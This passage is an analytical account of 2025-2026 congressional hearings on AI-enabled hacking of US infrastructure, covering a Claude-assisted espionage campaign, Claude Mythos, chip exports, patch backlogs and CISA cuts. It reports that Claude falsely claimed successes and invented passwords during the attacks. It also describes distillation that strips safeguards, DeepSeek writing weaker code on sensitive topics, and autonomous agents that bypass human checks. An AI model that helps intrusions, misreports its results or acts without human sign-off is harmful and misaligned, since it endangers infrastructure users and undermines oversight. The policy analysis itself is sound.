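The number members repeated most was Graham's estimate that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work. In his prepared statement, Graham described this as a share of the campaign's tasks, but in his oral testimony he described it as a share of the work that people previously had to do, which is not necessarily the same. Scanning a server and deciding to use a stolen password might each count as one task, although the second matters much more, so Claude could have performed 90 percent of the tasks while people made every important decision.

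Outside security researchers questioned Anthropic's report on these grounds. They also objected that the company had published little technical evidence, such as network addresses or malicious code samples, that others could use to check its account or search for the same intruders. They doubted that a model so prone to errors could have run most of a campaign.

Graham addressed some of this in his testimony. He said Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other leading AI developers. That could help those companies find the same group, but outsiders still could not check the findings. He acknowledged that Claude frequently invented passwords or reported successes that had not happened, so the operators had to verify its results. He did not explain how Anthropic had counted tasks, so the percentage is a rough description by the only company that could see the activity,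 and it can't be reliably compared with figures from other attacks.

The campaign is stronger evidence that AI reduces the labor of hacking than that it makes hacking more skillful. Graham said that Claude applied known methods at scale and did not produce fundamentally new ones. He thought later models might, which became a practical question with Claude Mythos in 2026. Even at 2025 skill levels, a group that needs only a few people to pursue 30 organizations can go after targets that were not worth the effort before.

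Zetter's July testimony gives utilities another reason for concern. Spying and sabotage look almost the same at first, because both begin with breaking in and moving through the network, and an intruder who came to steal can later decide to destroy. Claude carried out the early steps in this campaign, but Graham's account does not show that it could have gone on to operate a plant's equipment.

### Three requests

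Graham asked for three things. First, he wanted the government to test the most capable models for abilities that affect national security. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested Claude before release under a voluntary agreement, and he asked Congress to give the center a permanent basis in law. Second, he wanted better channels for AI companies and the government to warn each other about misuse, like those that banks and power companies use. Third, he called for making models useful and available to defenders, and cited an Anthropic tool that reviews code for flaws and suggests patches.

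Some of the requests fit the campaign better than others. Testing can reveal that a model is good at hacking, but the attackers used a model that Anthropic had already tested for this. Sharing warnings would have helped more directly, since the group could have moved to another company's model after Anthropic banned the group from its own. The third request, for tools for defenders, also describes Anthropic's business, though this alone does not make it wrong. When James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, later asked in writing about keeping AI safe as computing changes, Graham again listed three recommendations but replaced tools for defenders with controls on chip exports.

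### Google's case for defense

Hansen, the Google vice president responsible for security engineering, argued that AI could end a long-standing disadvantage for defenders, who have to stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for unknown flaws, had found one that attackers already knew about and planned to use, and Google reported it for patching before they could use it. A newer AI agent, CodeMender, wrote and checked patches. In *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, Hansen (2025) predicted that CodeMender would be the most significant advance in security in many years, but did not say how many flaws it had fixed or how often its patches worked.

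Google had also found malware that, while running, used a language model to write malicious functions on demand or disguise its own code. This was a small step toward the self-directing malware that Alex Stamos had warned of in 2023. Hansen wrote in his prepared statement that adversaries were "experimenting with" such malware in active operations, but in his spoken testimony he said they were "deploying" it. He called the development nascent both times.

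Coates thought AI mainly reduced the time, cost and skill an attack required. He cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten human participants in a test on a live network. Of the vulnerabilities the agent reported, 82 percent were real, so a defender using it would still have to identify and discard the rest.

His most useful figures, from a 2025 Verizon report, had little to do with AI. Organizations fully fixed only about 54 percent of the vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and the median repair took 32 days. Attackers began mass exploitation of flaws in CISA's catalog in a median of five days. The two medians cover different sets of flaws, but they suggest that slow repair is the main delay for defenders. Finding flaws faster, as Big Sleep does, will not close the gap between exploitation and repair. If AI helped defenders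 install patches in a week, they would gain 25 days, while attackers would gain four if it cut their time to one day.

Hansen proposed addressing slow patching by replacing old systems, which he said were the target of most successful attacks. Google sells the cloud services that would replace many of them. The fourth witness, Eddy Zervigon of the encryption company Quantum XChange, urged agencies to adopt new encryption immediately because adversaries were already collecting data to decrypt later with quantum computers.

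### The dispute over chip exports

President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat and the oversight subcommittee's ranking member, called this "extremely shocking" and accused Trump of favoring a donor. Magaziner asked whether anyone in the room wanted to defend selling such chips to a government that had just used AI in an attack, and nobody did. Coates shared his concern, because American companies can put safeguards on their own models but not on Chinese ones.

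Graham made the fullest argument for export controls. He wrote that the Chinese group had used an American model because American models were the best, and that this was partly because controls had limited China's access to advanced chips. Since the group had to use Claude, Anthropic could watch what it did, stop it and warn the government. If Chinese companies had enough chips to train models as good as Claude, the attackers would use those instead. In that case, he wrote, "we simply won't see the attacks coming."

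The campaign supports the middle of this argument. Anthropic caught the group because it was using Anthropic's service. The campaign does not show that chip controls kept China from having an equally good model, or how long they would preserve the gap. Graham himself wrote that many models available at the time could soon carry out such an attack. If so, the controls might provide only a short period of visibility, though even that would be valuable if defenders used it to patch. Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI companies and benefits commercially from rules that hold them back.

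Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who by then chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee, did not defend the sale, but he wanted countries in Latin America, Africa and Europe to depend on American technology instead of China's. He thought that which chips to share and which to hold back should be discussed privately. His argument is stronger for selling chips to those countries than for selling them to China.

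Coates raised a related risk from Chinese models inside American software. He cited research by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned Tibet or other subjects the Chinese government dislikes. He said this might be an unintended effect of the training data. He proposed that sellers disclose which AI models their software contains and where those models came from, much as Ian Swanson had proposed in 2023.

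### Lost expertise in government

The Democrats also argued that the administration was dismissing the people it needed. Bennie Thompson cited the staff losses at CISA and the administration's attempt, during the government shutdown, to fire the agency's employees who worked with outside companies. Walkinshaw said the government had also closed 18F, a unit that built software for federal agencies, and pushed out AI specialists it had recently recruited. He doubted that a new program of short-term hires from industry could replace them.

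None of the four witnesses was a government official, so nobody at the hearing could say what the cuts had done to CISA's work on AI. The losses are relevant to Graham's request for faster warnings, because someone at an agency has to receive warnings, check them and pass them on to utilities. Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked Graham how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see when criminals or spies misused AI tools. Graham said he did not know. Brecheen wanted to thank the part of the department that worked with Anthropic and asked Graham which part it was. Graham offered to follow up.

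## 2026: Models that find and exploit flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them by itself. The company thought it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Anthropic demonstrated the model to the committee behind closed doors on May 13. An earlier closed briefing had included OpenAI. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Two days later, Andy Ogles told the cybersecurity subcommittee that the order called for classified tests of the models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for developers to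 give the government early access, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

At the May briefing, members asked whether the government was using Mythos. The National Security Agency was using it, but CISA reportedly was not. That matters to utilities because the June order directs CISA to help them, rural hospitals and community banks get access to such tools.

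### An exploit developed with AI

At the June 4 hearing, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, reported the first case Google had confirmed of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. They planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google alerted the software's maker, which patched the flaw in time. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), she called this "the only confirmed" case and inferred that foreign states probably had others. She spoke less carefully at the hearing, where she did not mention that the patch came in time and later referred to criminals "creating zero days," in the plural.

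Joyce told members that these criminals had no access to the newest models. They used an existing model and built a harness, the software around a model that makes it operational. Restricting Mythos would therefore not have stopped them. But one exploit does not show that an older model with a good harness can produce as many exploits as Mythos, and Joyce did not explain how Google had determined AI's role in this one.

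Her other cases involved states. A suspected Chinese group had used AI agents to probe Asian technology companies, and a North Korean group had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze exploits. She described no AI-enabled attack on an American utility.

### Whether Mythos was a surprise

Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by six AI developers, including Anthropic and Google. He testified that the new hacking abilities matched forecasts more than a year old and were not a sudden jump. His prepared statement cited a prediction researchers made in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87 percent by early 2026. Leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of the year, and Mythos later scored 93. He also wrote that AI had been finding more real flaws: one in the database SQLite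 in 2024, 15 in a Berkeley study in spring 2025, and about 20 with Google's Big Sleep that summer.

The research group Epoch AI, by contrast, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Meserole's numbers cover programming and finding flaws, not how quickly models improved at writing exploits, the skill that turns a flaw into a break-in. He noted that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests both finding flaws and exploiting them, but we can't tell from a perfect score how far a model exceeds the test. Epoch AI's finding is evidence against his account of exploitation. It also strengthens his advice that AI companies should warn the government earlier,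 since a jump of seven months leaves officials less time to prepare.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Jack Cable helped build CISA's secure-by-design program before founding Corridor, which sells tools for securing AI-written code. "We won't be able to patch our way out of this," he told the subcommittee. Anthropic had used Mythos to find and disclose more than 1,500 vulnerabilities, but only 6 percent, or about 90, had fixes.

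Cable's prepared statement dated that figure to May 22, but he did not give the date in his spoken testimony. Anthropic had published its technical report on Mythos only 45 days before May 22, and some software makers had probably known about their flaws for much less time. The figure shows that the backlog was large early on, but not how long it would last. Mozilla had released fixes for 271 Firefox flaws whose discovery was attributed to Mythos, so a well-staffed software maker can fix hundreds.

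It is also unclear whether each new model will find many more flaws than the last. An earlier Claude model had found 22 in Firefox, which suggests a steep rise, but the developers of curl, a widely used open-source program, reported that Mythos found only one new flaw in it.

Cable wanted to prevent flaws instead of fixing them afterward. Mythos was still finding buffer overflows, errors first described in 1972 in which a program writes data past the space reserved for it. Memory-safe programming languages prevent them. He said AI could now rewrite old code in these languages in weeks, for thousands of dollars instead of millions. He asked Congress to fund a multibillion-dollar nonprofit to do this for important open-source software. This would help new products sooner than it would help controllers that plants installed decades ago.

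AI is also adding code that someone has to secure. Cable said that 13 percent of the changes AI coding agents make contain vulnerabilities, that giving the agents security guidance cuts vulnerabilities by 60 percent, and that developers are committing 14 times more code than in 2025. Starting from 100 changes, these figures combine as follows.

| Situation | Code changes | Changes with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
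| Starting point | 100 | 13 |
| 14 times more code, no guidance | 1,400 | 182 |
| 14 times more code, with guidance | 1,400 | about 73 |

Guidance prevents many flawed changes, but their number still rises more than fivefold. Guidance would have to prevent about 93 percent of them to keep the number at 13. The calculation is only illustrative, because the figures come from different populations. The 13 percent comes from Corridor's internal data, the 60 percent from its customers, and the growth figure from the code-hosting service GitHub, which also counts human-written code. Cable also said agents write safer code per line than people do, so the human-written code they replace may have had a higher rate of flaws.

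In his written testimony, he said that about a third of the code from the best models had "security or correctness issues" in an academic test. He told members at the hearing that the models introduced vulnerabilities a third of the time, although some of that code may have been incorrect without being insecure.

### Voluntary or mandatory vetting

Seth Magaziner thought the country had been lucky that Anthropic warned the government and gave defenders a head start. He asked what would have happened if the company had released Mythos to everyone or sold it to the highest bidder. Large financial institutions had told him that Mythos found thousands of flaws they had not known about. He welcomed the June order, which he understood to provide for a review of about 30 days, but called it "very dangerous" to let each developer decide whether to take part.

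Cable preferred the voluntary approach. He replied that open-weight models were only "a couple months behind," so attackers would soon have the same abilities whatever the leading companies did. He also said defenders would gain more from wide access. Magaziner was not persuaded, and his point about a head start still holds, because a bank can fix its most serious flaws in two months. Mandatory vetting has a different problem. Based on Cable's own 6 percent figure, most of the flaws would still be open at the end of a 30-day review.

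Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, did not answer Magaziner aloud, but in his prepared statement he opposed making companies ask permission before releasing models. He thought the government should secure its own systems instead. Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release.

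The government soon showed that it could compel companies anyway. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A law requiring vetting could at least specify the grounds and deadline for such a decision.

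Members also disagreed about who should do the vetting. Magaziner understood that the order gave the Treasury the main role, while a draft bill would give it to the Commerce Department. Michael McCaul had suggested that CISA was created for this kind of work. Meserole favored building on the testing expertise at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Wide access and Chinese models

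Cable wrote that Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi and Qwen matched frontier models released three to six months earlier, a longer gap than the one he gave Magaziner. Meserole estimated that American models led by four to six months, down from 12 to 18 months. Cable's source was a coding test and Meserole named no source, so neither established how far Chinese models trail in hacking.

Meserole blamed part of the change on distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can pass on the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. As evidence, he told the hearing that the gap had narrowed as a network of services for distilling American models grew. This is suggestive, but there could be other causes, such as better Chinese research. He said the Forum's members had not even discussed how to counter distillation together, for fear of breaking antitrust law.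 Ogles asked the witnesses to send him proposals.

In April, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, opened a joint investigation of Chinese AI models in American products, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). They began with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes an AI coding tool. Ogles feared that other countries would build their software on cheap Chinese models.

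Cable thought companies chose these models because no American open-weight model was as good, and he asked the government to support the development of better American ones with safeguards. That would reduce dependence on China, but it would not keep powerful models from criminals, who can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models too. Magaziner returned to chip exports, and again no witness defended them.

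Five days after the hearing, Anthropic launched a model of the same class as Mythos for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### Help for small utilities

Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked how a rural hospital or water district could keep up when AI gave it the same list of flaws as a large company. Cable answered that it needed better detection now and safer products later. He had told Ogles that fixing the basic weaknesses of such networks did not require frontier models. Joyce favored federal grants. Neither explained who would install the patches at a utility with no security staff.

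The subcommittee had heard a more practical answer on May 21, at its hearing on state and local defenses. Darby (2026), Tennessee's chief information officer, wrote that the state had received about $21 million over four rounds of federal grants and passed nearly all of it to local governments. The money helped secure 89,684 computers and other devices, train 21,236 employees and pay outside companies to manage security for local governments that had no computer staff. Organizations that took part for three years raised their scores on a national cybersecurity review by 19.2 percent. However, those that stayed may have been the most motivated, and the scores measure security practices rather than prevented break-ins.

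Kristin Darby also wrote that models like Mythos made monthly patching too slow. She asked for an emergency fund from which money could be approved within days. Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, told the same hearing that the federal government was withdrawing as the threat grew. It had stopped funding the center through which states share threat information, and CISA had no Senate-confirmed director. Joyce's case shows that criminals had acquired one important skill, but Ahern overstated the evidence when he wrote that the gap between the abilities of nation-states and criminals had vanished.

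### If an AI defender shuts off the water

Ramirez described an AI system that protects a city's water utility, mistakes a clean computer for an infected one, and cuts off access, causing the water system to fail. She asked Guariglia who would be responsible under current law. He did not know, and he was not sure what recourse a poor community would have.

Guariglia specializes in surveillance, and Ramirez did not ask Joyce, whose company promotes automated defense, the same question. Much would probably depend on the city's contract with the seller and on whether either had been careless. A small utility has little power to negotiate such a contract.

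In a prepared statement, Joyce recommended agents that write, check and apply patches by themselves, which "eliminates the human bottleneck." At a water plant, the person bypassed may be the only one who knows which pump cannot be restarted during the day. Meserole's statement proposed giving each agent only the powers its task requires, which would partly address this problem. A utility could let an agent raise an alarm but require it to ask a person before disconnecting a controller. This would reduce the harm from mistakes but give a fast intruder more time.

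### Surveillance and hoarded flaws

Guariglia's main warning about infrastructure was about flaws that the government finds and keeps secret to use for spying. The National Security Agency had done this with the flaw behind EternalBlue, an exploit that criminals and foreign states later used. He argued that such secrets were losing value because cheaper AI searches make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. He also said the June order would not stop agencies from using early access to models to collect more of these flaws.

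The argument is persuasive for flaws in software that American utilities run. It is weaker for flaws in software used mainly in foreign military networks, because disclosing them would deprive the United States of intelligence and protect few Americans. No one from an intelligence agency was on the panel to make that case.

He also feared that agencies would use general AI models to search Americans' messages and location data without a warrant, and he suggested narrower models built only for cyber defense. Those would be less useful for surveillance, but they might also be worse at finding flaws, since Mythos is a general-purpose model.

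### A war game, a report and a week of outages

In July, members of the committee and the select committee on China took part in a closed war game. The scenario began with a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027. An AI agent trained on public documents about American and Chinese cyber strategy then simulated attacks on ports, freight rail and utilities, and members had to decide which networks to defend first. McCaul, who led the game, said China was three to five months behind in AI. Because a war game's designers decide what the attackers can do, the game is not evidence that such attacks would succeed.

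The committee's 103-page report for the 25th anniversary of September 11 warned that AI let unsophisticated attackers attempt complex operations that once required far greater resources, according to *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks* (House, 2026). Meserole had given some support for this in June, when he described low-skilled criminals selling AI-generated ransomware.

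On November 18, the full House Committee on Homeland Security held its annual threats hearing, *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland*. Outages had just hit the Federal Aviation Administration, Microsoft and major banks. Gooding (2026) reported in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told members the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* that officials mentioned patching in particular. If they were right, the outages illustrate a risk of Cable's backlog, because operators who hurry to install hundreds of patches on old systems may cause some of the disruption they are trying to prevent. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expected businesses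 to struggle to upgrade aging systems as AI found more flaws.

### CISA's staff and the unfinished bills

When CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, testified before the committee early in 2026, Bennie Thompson entered an internal agency report into the record. The report listed at least 998 employees who had quit, lost their jobs or transferred since Trump took office, including 65 whom the administration had forced to move to other agencies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Garbarino also called for a stable workforce and clear leadership. Gottumukkala had conceded in a November 2025 memo that the losses limited what CISA could do, according to Thompson's *Amendment to H. Res. 1128* (2026). He had left the post by March.

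Thompson said in September that the administration's budget for fiscal 2027 would remove another 900 positions from CISA, but by November the agency was trying to hire. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead it.

Congress had not settled the future of the 2015 information-sharing law when Starks reviewed its prospects on November 4. Both parties and industry wanted a long renewal, but Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, was the main obstacle. Republican leaders could bypass Paul by attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill or a spending bill, or they could pass a short-term extension.

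The PILLAR Act, the House-passed bill to renew the state and local grants, was also still pending when Cable urged Congress to pass it in June. In November, Thompson still listed extending the grants as a priority, so Congress had evidently not settled that either. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The new majority and the December hearing

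Democrats won both chambers in November and will set the committee's agenda from January. House Democrats plan to investigate the cuts to cyber defense, according to *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Thompson told Starks that the first task was to help CISA rehire experts who can help companies defend against AI-enabled attacks. The administration abolished the council through which the government and infrastructure companies coordinated, and Thompson also wants a working replacement. Experts also expected faster work on AI security and new grants for struggling local utilities, according to *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress* (Geller, 2026).

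The majority will be able to question officials and shape CISA's budget, but Trump can veto its bills. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire is in line to replace Paul as chair of the Senate committee, though a single senator can still delay legislation.

Before then, the subcommittee will meet on December 10 to discuss frontier AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The House Homeland Security Committee announced that Robert Lee of Dragos and Tatyana Bolton, who both testified at the 2025 Stuxnet hearing, are due to return. Encryption has become more urgent since December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The information-sharing law is due to lapse the day after the hearing.
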